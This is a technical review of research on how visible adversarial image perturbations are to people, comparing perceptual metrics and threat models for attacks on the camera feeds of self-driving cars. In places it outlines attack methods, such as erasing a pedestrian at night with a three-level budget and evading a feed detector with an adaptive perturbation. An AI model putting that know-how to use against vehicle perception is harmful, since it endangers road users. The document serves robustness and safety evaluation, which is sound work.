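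Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, looked at a few hundred altered photographs themselves and put the visibility limit at about 15 levels for one-step gradient-sign perturbations. For perturbations from the slower L-BFGS search, which concentrates its changes on the object, they put it at an average change of 15 levels and a largest single change of 100. They call these rough estimates that depend strongly on the image and the network. At the L-BFGS limit, the perturbation was slightly visible in almost all cases, so it must have been visible in many pictures at well below that size.

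Sen and colleagues ran a proper experiment, and participants noticed much smaller changes. They recruited 68 people online and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. Each participant started from an unaltered picture of a panda, a macaw or a cat, 299 pixels square, and used the arrow keys to strengthen or weaken a perturbation until it was just noticeable. They could return to the original at any time. Each picture had ten kinds of perturbation. Eight were artificial and raised the chosen colour values that were below 128 and lowered those at or above it. The other two came from the gradient-sign method and PGD.

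The table gives some of the median JNDs in levels per colour value. The figures for the attacks and the macaw are converted from the norms that Sen and colleagues report. The panda figure is a plain average, and the macaw figure is a root-mean-square average.

| Picture | Change | Colour values changed | Median JND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Red only, at random pixels | 288 | 57.5 |
| Panda | All colours, at random pixels | 288 | 31 |
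| Panda | Central square, 101×101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 |
| Panda | Whole picture, artificial | 268,203 | 9.5 |
| Panda | Whole picture, one-step gradient sign | nearly all | 4 |
| Macaw | Whole picture, artificial | 268,203 | 8.5 |
| Macaw | Whole picture, PGD | – | 2 |
| Cat | Red only, at random pixels | 288 | 62 |
| Cat | Red only, around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| Cat | Central rectangle, 8×12 pixels | 288 | 35 |
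| Cat | Central square, 101×101 pixels | 30,603 | 12 |

Half of the participants had noticed the gradient-sign perturbation by four levels, on a picture that papers have often used to illustrate imperceptible attacks. The artificial change to the whole picture had to be more than twice as large for half of them to notice it. That change pushes every colour value towards the middle of the range, which mostly makes the picture look slightly flatter, whereas an attack adds a new pattern. The location of a change also mattered. People noticed altered red values around the cat's eyes at 37 levels, but needed 62 when the same number of changes were scattered at random.

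*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) used a same–different test. Online participants saw one picture for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and another picture for a second, then said whether the two pictures were the same. The pictures came from ImageNet, and in most pairs one picture contained a perturbation. The researchers collected about 14,000 answers, five for each of 2,800 pairs. Participants called 4.1% of the identical pairs different.

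The next table shows how often they answered "different" for seven attacks, each at three sizes. The L2 sizes assume 224×224-pixel images, the network's usual input. The last two attacks limit the LPIPS distance, an image-difference measure explained below.

| Attack | Sizes tested | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ budget | 2, 4 and 8 levels | 7% | 11% | 39% |
| L2 budget | 1.5, 3.1 and 6.2 levels (root mean square) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
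| Changes to JPEG frequencies | 0.0625, 0.125 and 0.25 | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Small shifts in pixel position (StAdv) | 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Smooth recolouring (ReColorAdv) | 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12 | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| Perceptual PGD | LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| Lagrangian perceptual attack | LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 | 14% | 27% | 45% |

Correcting for false alarms with the formula for P(s) gives true detection rates of about 3% at two levels, 7% at four and 36% at eight. On this evidence, few people in a brief comparison notice a perturbation of two levels, but one at the customary budget of eight is visible too often to be called imperceptible. These averages also don't show how detection varied between pictures. A rate of 11% could mean that every pair had a small chance of detection, or that one picture in ten had a smooth background on which nearly everyone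 saw the noise.

At four levels, Laidlaw and colleagues' participants called 11% of the pairs different, while half of Sen and colleagues' participants had already noticed the change to the panda. The viewing conditions probably explain much of this gap. Sen and colleagues' participants had unlimited time, and each key press replaced the picture with a slightly different one in the same place, so a change could show up as a flicker. Laidlaw and colleagues showed a blank screen between the pictures, which removes that cue and makes people compare the second picture with their memory of the first. The perturbations also differed, because Laidlaw and colleagues computed theirs against classifiers trained to resist that attack, and the patterns that fool such a network may look different from those that fool an ordinary one.

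Which result to use depends on the inspector. A person who can flip between the original and altered pictures is far more sensitive to changes than one who sees only the altered picture. Neither experiment tested the second case, although Sen and colleagues point out that a human inspector in practice may not have the original. People are therefore probably worse at spotting a perturbation in an unfamiliar image than the JNDs in both studies suggest.

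### Why no pixel norm fits

The Lp size of a perturbation is (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), where p = 2 gives L2 and the limit of large p gives L∞. Changing s colour values by a levels each gives a size of a·s^(1/p). If people noticed every perturbation at the same Lp size, the just-noticeable difference (JND) in a would be inversely proportional to s^(1/p).

In the panda results, the just-noticeable difference (JND) was 31 levels when 288 values were changed at random pixels, with all three colours changed together. Changing the whole picture affects 931 times as many values. For a change that size, an L2 limit predicts a JND of about one level (31/√931), and an L∞ limit predicts 31. The observed JND for the gradient-sign attack was four levels. An Lp limit with p = 3 predicts 3.2, which is quite close.

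However, no value of p can fit all the results. The artificial change to the whole picture affects about as many values as the gradient-sign attack, so any pixel norm predicts nearly the same JND for both, but the median JNDs were 9.5 and 4 levels, respectively. Sen and colleagues found similar mismatches in statistical tests on pairs of artificial perturbations. They also tested and rejected three measures that are not pixel norms: the structural similarity index (SSIM), the distance between two pictures' activations in a neural network, and the earth mover's distance, which compares the pictures' histograms of colour values.

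They calculated each measure at every participant's JND, divided it by the measure's value for the original picture compared with a black one, and took the measure that varied least as the best approximation. This was the pixel 3-norm, although it still varied a lot between perturbations. The result could depend on their choice of ten perturbations, several of which changed only a few pixels and don't resemble an attack on a camera image.

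Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, points out that slightly rotating or shifting a picture changes many pixel values and so gives a large Lp size, but a viewer can hardly see any difference. Removing a few important edges can change what a picture seems to show, even though the Lp size is small.

### SSIM

SSIM compares two pictures in small windows, such as 7×7 pixels, and averages the results. For each window, let μ be the mean of the pixel values, σ their standard deviation and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two pictures. The score is a product of terms for brightness, contrast and structure:

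SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)/(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)] · [(2σₓσᵧ + C₂)/(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)] · [(σₓᵧ + C₃)/(σₓσᵧ + C₃)].

The constants prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1.

Unlike a pixel norm, SSIM partly accounts for masking. With the usual settings, C₃ is half of C₂, so the last two terms combine into (2σₓᵧ + C₂)/(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂), where C₂ is 58.5 for 8-bit images. Random noise with a standard deviation of four levels in a uniform patch of sky gives 58.5/(16 + 58.5), or 0.79. In foliage whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 30 levels, the same noise gives 1858.5/1874.5, or 0.99.

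Averaging SSIM over windows can cancel this advantage. If a tenth of the picture is sky and the rest is foliage, the overall score is 0.97, although the sky is visibly noisy. SSIM also doesn't account for the screen or the viewing distance, so the score is the same whether the viewer sits 30 centimetres away or three metres. In Sen and colleagues' data, the SSIM value at the JND differed clearly between the gradient-sign attack and the artificial change to the whole panda. Changes therefore don't become visible below any single SSIM value, and the scores reported for attacks on path planners can't be used to tell whether those attacks are visible.

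### LPIPS

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares the activations of a neural network instead of pixel values. The calculation runs both pictures through an image classifier such as AlexNet and records the outputs of several layers. At each position in a layer, it scales the list of activations to length 1, so that only their relative strengths count. It then divides by the square root of the layer's area, so that large layers don't dominate, and joins everything into one long list φ(x). The distance between two pictures is

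d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

The original version also weights the activations to match a set of human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out.

In the experiment, the average LPIPS distance of each attack, computed with AlexNet, correlated at r = 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. Other networks gave slightly lower correlations. Even an untrained network with random weights gave a better correlation than L2 size, so part of the benefit seems to come from comparing local patterns rather than from anything the network has learned about objects.

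The 0.94 correlation is for averages over attacks, not individual images, so LPIPS could rank attacks well and still poorly predict whether a particular frame looks altered. Each attack also appeared at three sizes, and any measure that grows with the size of the perturbation would show some correlation for that reason alone.

Attacks designed to stay within an LPIPS limit show the problem more directly. At a limit of 0.5, participants called 9% of the pairs different under perceptual PGD and 27% under the Lagrangian attack. PGD may not have reached the limit, which could explain part of the gap, but the Lagrangian attack was also stronger against the classifier. LPIPS is itself a neural network and can be fooled like any other, so an attack that searches for the most damaging picture within an LPIPS limit can find one that has a small LPIPS distance from the original but looks obviously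 different to people.

Papers also need to state how they calculated LPIPS, because Laidlaw and colleagues got distances about twice as large with AlexNet as with ResNet-50. An LPIPS of 0.14 in a driving paper can be compared with the limit of 0.5 in their study only if both used the same network, layers and weights. Like SSIM, LPIPS doesn't account for viewing distance.

### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

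Sen and colleagues rejected a network-based distance, while Laidlaw and colleagues found that one worked well, but they tested different measures. Sen and colleagues compared only the last hidden layer of Inception V3, without scaling. Their attacks were built to fool that same network, so they moved its last layer a long way. For the macaw, the median distance at the JND was 13.6 under PGD and 1.8 when red values changed at random pixels. Laidlaw and colleagues used LPIPS, which also draws on earlier layers that respond more to edges and textures, and they calculated it with a separate network.

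The two studies also set different standards. A measure passed Sen and colleagues' test only if every just noticeable change had the same distance, while Laidlaw and colleagues asked whether more visible attacks had larger distances on average. A measure can fail the first test and still do well on the second. SSIM and the pixel 3-norm might have looked better if judged by correlation, and LPIPS might well have failed if tested on single pixels and coloured boxes.

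### Colour distance and frequency limits

Some attacks limit the colour distance instead of the change in pixel values. The simplest version converts each pixel to CIELAB, a colour space that represents lightness as L* and colour as a* and b*, and calculates

ΔE = √(ΔL*² + Δa*² + Δb*²).

CIELAB is a color space designed so that pairs of colors the same distance apart look roughly equally different. People often treat a distance (ΔE) of about 1 as just noticeable between two plain patches side by side.

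ΔE works for patches of paint but not for fine patterns. Raising all three colour channels of a mid-grey by two levels gives a ΔE of about 0.8, while raising only blue gives 1.2, so by this measure the blue change should be more visible. That may be right for a large patch. In a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, the blue change is much harder to see, because the eye resolves fine differences in colour far less well than differences in luminance. A limit on ΔE at each pixel also doesn't account for masking.

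Frequency-weighted limits address the width of the pattern. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition*, argue that a fixed L∞ limit treats all parts of an image identically, although human sensitivity varies with frequency. Their attack builds the perturbation from the same 64 wave patterns that JPEG uses, and each pattern has its own limit,

t = M·T / (2c₁c₂(L_max − L_min)),

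where T is the smallest luminance difference that a model of human vision predicts people can see at that frequency. M is 255, L_max and L_min are the display's highest and lowest luminance, and c₁ and c₂ are scaling constants of the transform. The division turns a luminance into brightness levels.

The model needs a viewing distance, and Deng and Karam suggest 60 centimetres. At that distance, on the monitor described earlier, the wave patterns along one direction range from 2.6 to 18 cycles per degree. At 30 centimetres they range from 1.3 to 9, so a limit calculated for 60 centimetres could be too high for someone who leans closer to the screen.

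Deng and Karam then loosen the limits for high frequencies, because this strengthens the attack without, in their judgement, making it much more visible. The final perturbation may therefore exceed the JND computed by their own model. They also assume a uniform mid-grey background, since a perturbation meant for every image can't adapt to the detail in any one image. The same limit applies in the sky and in the trees, so the method accounts for frequency but not for masking.

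### Influence without awareness

A perturbation may affect people's choices even when they can't say what has changed. The first experiments on this used changes that people could easily see. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues used perturbations of 32 levels, which they chose to be noticeable but too small to change what the picture shows.

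The 38 participants sat 61 centimetres from a screen in a dimly lit room. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of high-contrast random patterns that cut short the viewer's processing of it. Participants then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers computed the perturbations to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that blurs the picture towards the edges, as human vision does. As a control, they turned the same perturbation upside down before they added it to the picture. This kept its size and texture but changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of the pictures.

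People made more mistakes with the perturbation the right way up than upside down. To check that it did more than degrade the image, Elsayed and colleagues showed participants objects that belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane altered by a perturbation of 40 levels so that the networks would classify it as a dog. Asked to choose between cat and dog, participants picked the class targeted by the attack more than half the time. The researchers also noticed that the perturbations often altered edges or used dark regions, where a change of a given number of levels produces more contrast.

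*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment. The perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. In a version with unlimited viewing and only cats and dogs, the error rate was still 13.5% against 8.9%. The perturbation may therefore have covered up useful parts of the animal, which would explain some of the effect without any similarity between human and machine vision.

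Veerabadran and colleagues then tested perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. In the most convincing of these experiments, one version might push a network towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", although the photograph showed neither. In some blocks of trials participants chose the picture that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Someone who chose the sharper or less noisy picture whatever the question would score 50% on average.

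With perturbations of two levels, 389 participants chose the picture that matched the attack on 52% of trials. A neural network that was not used to compute the perturbations did so on 85.3%. If choices were random whenever the perturbation had no effect, the perturbation determined about 4% of people's choices and 71% of the network's. The effect on people was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. Averaged over all four sizes, participants chose the matching picture on 55% to 57% of trials.

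Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, report that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary, so they were evidently unaware of what influenced them. This informal account doesn't measure how often people could see a difference between the pictures. Still, the perturbation must have reached the visual system in some form, or it couldn't have moved the average off 50%. A perturbation of two levels can therefore be too small for most people to report in a same–different test and still be enough to bias a forced choice.

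Participants made few errors when asked directly what a single altered picture showed, even at 16 levels, so the experiment does not show that small perturbations make people misidentify things. Participants also did not have to act on what they saw. A driver deciding whether there is a pedestrian ahead has far stronger evidence than the faint trace of a cat added to a picture of an omelette, so we can infer little about the driver's decision from a two-point bias that appears when all other information is equal.

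Earlier studies disagree on how far people and networks respond to the same features. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often predict the label a network will give to an adversarial image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that the agreement was weak, and close to chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of images and answers. It attributes much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour. The images in both studies had obvious patterns or were wholly synthetic, so neither shows what happens with a perturbation of two levels. Borji considers the effects in the 2018 experiment small and asks for further controls, including blur.

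The type of network used to make a perturbation also affected people's choices. In a final experiment at 16 levels, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of a picture perturbed toward the same wrong class, one made with a convolutional network and the other with a transformer. Participants chose the transformer's version on 60% to 63% of trials. Its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people's preference was weakly correlated with the strength of those edges. Two perturbations with the same L∞ size can therefore differ in how much they influence people, as well as in how visible they are.

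## Which kind of undetectability matters for road safety

The visibility experiments tested people looking at pictures on a screen, but usually nobody looks at the camera's pictures in a moving car. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri note in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that the outputs of perception feed planning and control with limited or no human oversight. Anyone who calls a perturbation undetectable on the road therefore has to say who would otherwise have detected it.

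### Who would have to miss the change

| Observer | What the observer has to go on | What sets the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Person comparing two images | The original and the altered picture | The just noticeable difference, a few levels in the experiments |
| Driver | The road and the car's movements | The size of the driving error |
| Engineer reviewing logs | Recorded pictures and outputs, usually without an original | Whether anything looks odd enough to investigate |
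| Software with a trusted copy or checksum | An exact record of the original | Any change at all |
| Software without one | The incoming pictures only | The kinds of change it has learned to recognise |

In attack papers, "undetectable" usually means that a person comparing the clean and perturbed images cannot tell them apart. On the road, that comparison is possible only if someone has kept a clean copy of the same frame.

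A driver watching the road can't see a change to the camera feed, however large it is. Electromagnetic interference with a camera's electronics, for example, can put coloured stripes across its pictures. Anyone who looked at the pictures would see the stripes at once, but the driver would see an ordinary road. In *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, Liao, Yan and colleagues simulated such stripes on 10,000 street photographs and tested three driving networks. With 13 to 20 stripes in each daytime picture, the average precision of one network, YOLOP, fell from 78% to 29%, and its score for marking the drivable area fell from 92% to 80%.

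A driver can notice an attack through the car's behaviour. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second with its front wheels pointing one degree too far to the right is half a metre off course after about 1.25 seconds. If the driver notices then and needs another second to correct the steering, the car will be 1.6 metres off course, which is outside a typical lane. A driver can therefore detect an attack too late to keep the car in its lane. A driver might also never notice an error that feedback holds at 20 centimetres, however large the perturbation that caused it.

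An engineer who reviews logs has more time, but too many images to check them all. A camera that records 20 frames per second produces 72,000 per hour, so the engineer will probably look only at the seconds around an incident. Without the original image for comparison, the engineer could mistake a faint pattern for sensor noise or compression artifacts.

Whether a perturbation can be detected afterwards also depends on where the recorder sits. If it saves the picture before the perturbation enters, running the network again on the saved picture gives a different output from the one in the log. This mismatch points to tampering even if the perturbation was too small to see. If the recorder saves the altered picture without loss, running the network again reproduces the error, which then looks like an ordinary failure of the network. Lossy compression makes the two cases harder to tell apart,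 because it can erase part of the perturbation from the log.

Software can detect far smaller changes to an image than any person can. If the camera attaches a cryptographic checksum to each picture, a computer that receives the picture can detect a change of one level in one colour value. This works only for changes made after the camera attaches the checksum. It can't detect a pattern on a sign or interference with the sensor, because the camera would attach a valid checksum to the altered picture.

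### A fixed budget as a reproducible test

Most research on robustness sets these differences aside and uses one small budget, such as 8/255, for every picture. The best argument for this is that the original picture's label still applies if the alteration is small enough, which has little to do with hiding the alteration. Testers need the right label for every altered picture to score a network, and people can't label millions of new pictures. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, describe this reuse of labels as label propagation, although they criticize how the field uses such budgets.

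Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, add that a claim of robustness needs a stated limit, or no experiment could refute it. A limit on pixel changes is precise enough for another laboratory to repeat the test. They admit that such a limit is a highly simplified model of real threats, but consider it almost certain that a network that fails under small pixel changes will also fail under more realistic ones. A test with a fixed limit can therefore at least rule networks out.

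That inference is safe only if a realistic attacker can make every change the test allows. An attacker who can rewrite the camera feed can do this, but one who paints a sign can't set each pixel separately, and a printed pattern can lose its effect with distance. Failure at two levels is therefore strong evidence about attacks on the feed, but much weaker evidence about physical changes to the street.

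The argument from labels also doesn't require the change to be invisible. A perturbation of eight levels can be visible against a clear sky, but the labels for road and pavement remain correct. In the dark, the same perturbation can remove an object from the picture. Suppose a pedestrian in dark clothes has a colour value of 10 and the background has a value of 4. A budget of three levels is enough to bring both to 7 and erase the pedestrian. No network could then find the pedestrian in that frame, but the original label would count this as the network's error. A budget that is harmless in daylight photographs therefore needs checking before anyone uses it on night scenes.

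### Why an attacker may not need to hide

Gilmer and colleagues ask what a real attacker would have to conceal. They distinguish five constraints, each of which leaves the attacker more freedom than the one before:

- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** the attacker has to start from a given picture, and no person may be able to tell the altered version from it.
- **Content-preserving perturbation:** the attacker has to start from a given picture but may alter it visibly, as long as it still shows the same thing. People who stream boxing matches illegally do this when they crop the video to evade copyright filters.
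- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may supply any picture that looks real to a person.
- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may supply anything that carries a certain content, as a spam email must carry its advertisement.
- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker may supply anything at all, like a thief who is trying to unlock a stolen phone.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reports finding no compelling example of a real product or service whose attackers would need an indistinguishable perturbation. Papers on defences often mention altered stop signs, but an attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign could cover it with a bag or knock it over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and from any angle. Wind also knocks signs over, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs even without attackers.

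The argument is stronger for attacks on the camera feed. An attacker who can change every pixel by two levels can usually change it by 200, or replace the picture with an old recording. If the same access also lets them control the steering and brakes, they don't need to fool the network. They therefore have no reason to keep to a limit of two levels. Borji notes that nobody can inspect every input to a system that runs at scale, and concludes that errors caused by visible changes matter as much as those caused by imperceptible ones.

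Defences against small perturbations can also cause more mistakes on ordinary pictures, as training on strong noise did for the segmentation network of Fischer and colleagues. This makes it easier to carry out what Gilmer and colleagues call a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for the system to make a mistake on an ordinary picture.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees with part of this in a passage of his own. He argues that errors which an attacker can find easily and repeat reliably deserve extra weight, and that the right balance depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a defence adds c percentage points of error on ordinary pictures and removes r points under attack. If all errors are equally harmful, the defence reduces the total only when the share of pictures under attack exceeds

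c / (c + r).

With c = 6 and r = 50, that share is about 11%. The paper reproduces a real comparison in which one defence became worthwhile at 7.1% and another was never the best choice.

Attacks on cars are surely much rarer than that. But an attacker can choose the moment when an error would do the most harm, such as the approach to a junction. If an error under attack is on average 100 times as harmful as an ordinary one, the 11% in the example falls to about 0.12%. The decision therefore depends heavily on the harm per error, which accuracy scores don't measure.

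### Delayed discovery and tests without an attacker

Gilmer and colleagues concede that an attacker can deny a less noticeable attack more easily and may be able to use it for longer. Suppose a visible change to a road sign affects every passing car but is repaired after a day, while an invisible change affects one car in ten for 30 days. The invisible change then affects three times as many cars. This is the best security argument for studying small perturbations, but the change only has to avoid making maintenance crews and engineers suspicious. It can therefore be much larger than one that a person comparing two images couldn't detect.

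Crude sabotage may also fail where a subtle change works. Software can easily recognise a black or frozen picture, and the car can then slow down and stop. A perturbation of a few levels leaves a moving, plausible picture that passes such checks. This weakens the claim that anyone with access to the feed could do more harm by cruder means, unless the attacker also controls the brakes.

Another reply is that worst-case testing is useful even without an attacker. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) gives the example of testing how a self-driving car copes with the worst case even if nobody is expected to try to make it crash. Carlini and colleagues explain that random tests may not be enough, because if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attack searches for failures directly, and if a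 powerful attack finds none, they regard this as strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't cause one either.

The evidence is much weaker in the other direction, because a successful attack proves that a failure exists but gives almost no information about how often it will occur on the road. By the first-order estimate, random changes to a 320×160 picture have less than a one in 10²⁰⁰ chance of having even a tenth of the effect of a worst-case perturbation of the same size. A network can therefore fail under an attack of one level but never fail because of pixel noise of one level in the lifetime of every car ever built.

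A network that withstands every change of up to two levels may still fail in fog, glare or frost, which change many pixels by far more. Testing safety when no attacker is involved requires a range of changes that resembles what happens to cameras, and a principle for deciding how far that range should extend.

### Deriving a requirement from human performance

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) argue that if a change to a picture doesn't affect people's decisions, it shouldn't affect the network's either, whether or not people notice the change. For example, people notice when a windscreen is frosted, but if they can still recognise the cars through it, the network should too.

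Hu and colleagues first chose image changes that could cause accidents. They compared 50 image transformations from two software collections with a published checklist of computer vision hazards, which has 1,470 entries, 954 of them about single images. They judged 45 transformations relevant to safety, narrowed these to the 31 that can vary continuously, and chose eight that match different entries on the checklist.

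The next step was a common scale, since a setting for blur can't be compared with one for brightness. They define the visual change Δv between an original x and a transformed picture x′ as

Δv = 0 if VSNR(x, x′) = ∞ or VIF(x, x′) > 1, and Δv = 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise.

VSNR and VIF (visual information fidelity) measure the difference between two images. VSNR is infinite when its model of human vision predicts that nobody can see the change. VIF is 1 for a picture as good as the original, falls towards 0 as quality drops, and exceeds 1 if the change improves the picture. Δv therefore runs from 0 to 1 and can't be converted into levels out of 255.

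About 2,000 people then took part in an online experiment. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and participants said whether the picture contained a car. For each transformation, the experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in both original and transformed versions. Five people judged each version, and no one saw two versions of the same photograph. The experiment produced 80,000 answers.

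To find the human-tolerated range, Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs by Δv, divided them into intervals and smoothed the results. They then used a statistical test to find the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. They did this separately for accuracy and for consistency, which is how often people gave the same answer for the transformed picture as for the original.

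| Transformation | Accuracy holds up to Δv = | Consistency holds up to Δv = |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Red, green and blue shift | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Each threshold becomes a requirement that software can check. For frost, a network's accuracy on pictures with a visual change of up to 0.84 must be at least as high as on the originals. Its answers must also stay the same as often on pictures with a change of up to 0.91 as on pictures that have barely changed. A manufacturer could test this consistency requirement on unlabelled footage. A change of 0.91 corresponds to a VIF of only 0.09, so the requirement covers changes that are far from imperceptible.

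The last step is to test a network. For each transformation, the software draws 200 batches of 50 photographs, transforms them at random within the tolerated range, and estimates the drop in performance d and its standard error s. The network passes if

d + 1.645s ≤ 0,

which gives 95% confidence that performance hasn't dropped at all. The classifier ResNet-50 lost 0.45 percentage points of accuracy under Gaussian noise, with a standard error of 0.61. The sum is 1.45, so it failed.

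None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. But with the same standard error, even a network that lost no accuracy would have failed, because the sum would still be about 1. Losses on ImageNet photographs were mostly below half a percentage point, while on the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures they reached eight points for one network under contrast changes. For a safety case, the size of the loss would be more useful than the pass-or-fail result, and the requirement could perhaps permit a small loss.

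### How far the human-tolerated range can be trusted

The thresholds are less exact than two decimal places suggest. For frost, people's accuracy drops at 0.84, but the consistency of their answers drops only at 0.91. Accuracy can't fall unless some answers change, so part of the gap probably comes from the statistics. For brightness, Hu and colleagues give thresholds of 0.80 and 0.86 in their text, but 0.87 for both in their results table.

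The method also treats a drop that is too small to detect as no drop. With 20 intervals, 250 answers in each, and 95% accuracy on the original images, people's accuracy would have to fall by about 2.3 percentage points before a test at the 5% level detected it. With fewer participants, the tolerated range would get wider and the requirement stricter, even though people's eyesight had not changed. A fixed limit, such as a drop of one percentage point, would avoid this.

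Recognising a car in a photograph is also much easier than driving. A driver has more than 200 milliseconds and sees the scene move, which should widen the tolerated range, but may have to find a distant pedestrian at dusk, which should narrow it. Hu and colleagues say that the thresholds apply only to the kind of pictures in the experiment, and the CIFAR-10 result, where accuracy under frost held up only to 0.61, supports them. A carmaker would need new experiments with its own cameras, roads and tasks. Hu and colleagues expect the method to extend to detection and segmentation, but they tested only classification.

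For small perturbations, a more basic problem is that the test draws its transformations at random. A worst-case perturbation of one level is tiny compared with the noise that people tolerate, so it lies well inside the tolerated range, but random sampling would practically never produce it. A network could therefore meet the noise requirement and still fail under an attack of a quarter of a level. The test could instead search for the worst picture within the range, but the search could exploit weaknesses in VIF, as attacks did with LPIPS, and find pictures that look worse to people than their VIF scores indicate. People would then have to repeat the task on those pictures.

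Even so, the human-tolerated range suits road safety better than a visibility threshold. It is based on whether the picture still contains the information needed for driving, which a network must use, and it applies in the same way whether the change came from an attacker, the weather or a faulty lens. A fixed small budget is also useful, as a low-compute test for failures that random sampling misses.

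### Software that checks the camera feed

A second network can monitor the camera feed when no person is watching it. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built such a detector in *AD²*. Its input is images from three cameras at two successive moments. A small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. One transformer block then compares the three views, which overlap at the edges, and another compares the two moments. The detector labels the input as normal, blurred by acoustic interference, striped by electromagnetic interference, or altered by a bounded perturbation that makes object detectors report objects that aren't there.

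The detector made no mistakes on 4,450 test samples, while CyberDet, the best of the four older methods in the comparison, reached 98.1%. The detector has 1.1 million parameters and takes 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a graphics card, so it would be fast enough to use in a car.

The perfect score comes from an easy test. The detector was tested on the same three kinds of attack it had seen in training, though on pictures from a different simulated route. A detector that works on known attacks may miss a new one. Another method in the comparison, which looks for departures from normal pictures, found all the blurred pictures but put nearly all the normal, striped and perturbed ones into a single class. Software can therefore fail to separate pictures even when the difference is obvious to people, as it is with coloured stripes.

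Measuring the false-alarm rate requires a much larger test. The detector raised no alarms on the 1,780 normal samples among the 4,450 tested. If the samples were independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17% at 95% confidence, or about one false alarm every 30 seconds at 20 samples per second. The samples came from a single route, so they are not fully independent and the uncertainty is larger. Sahu and colleagues suggest that an alarm could make the car stop safely, but stopping without reason on a motorway is also a hazard.

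They also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and leave informed attackers to future work. They argue that acoustic or electromagnetic interference would have to be extremely precise to deceive both the detector and the driving network. That is plausible for interference, but it doesn't apply to the perturbation that creates false objects, where the attacker sets pixel values directly and could search for one perturbation that misleads both networks.

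Carlini and colleagues call defence against an uninformed attacker an "absolute bare-minimum" that does not show whether a defence will withstand later attacks. Gilmer and colleagues explain the difference by who moves first. If the attacker's method is fixed, the defender has the great advantage of being able to collect examples and train a detector on them. If the attacker moves second, those examples are out of date. Carlini and Wagner defeated many early detectors of altered pictures by moving second. Sahu and colleagues therefore show that software can recognise three known attacks in simulation, but the detection rate against an attacker who adapts is unknown.

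### Standards and law

Vehicle rules are generally based on risk rather than on what people can see. ISO 21448 is the international standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun. Other standards cover deliberate attacks. ISO/PAS 8800 gives further guidance on AI in road vehicles. Under both documents, manufacturers set and justify their own acceptance criteria, so neither is likely to contain a universal limit in pixel levels. Experiments like those of Hu and colleagues could help justify these criteria.

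UN Regulation 155 covers deliberate interference. To get a vehicle type approved, the manufacturer must have a cybersecurity management system and must assess and reduce the risks to the vehicle. The regulation lists general threats, including manipulated data and unauthorised access, but sets no visibility threshold for changes to camera images. Under the regulation, a perturbation matters because of the harm it can do and the access it requires. NIST AI 100-2, a report by the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning and defines the terms used to describe them. It is a voluntary reference and does not set a pass/fail test for cars.

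Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the legal provision closest to this subject. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. The threats that providers must address, where appropriate, include inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no numerical limit on perturbations and covers them whether or not they are perceptible.

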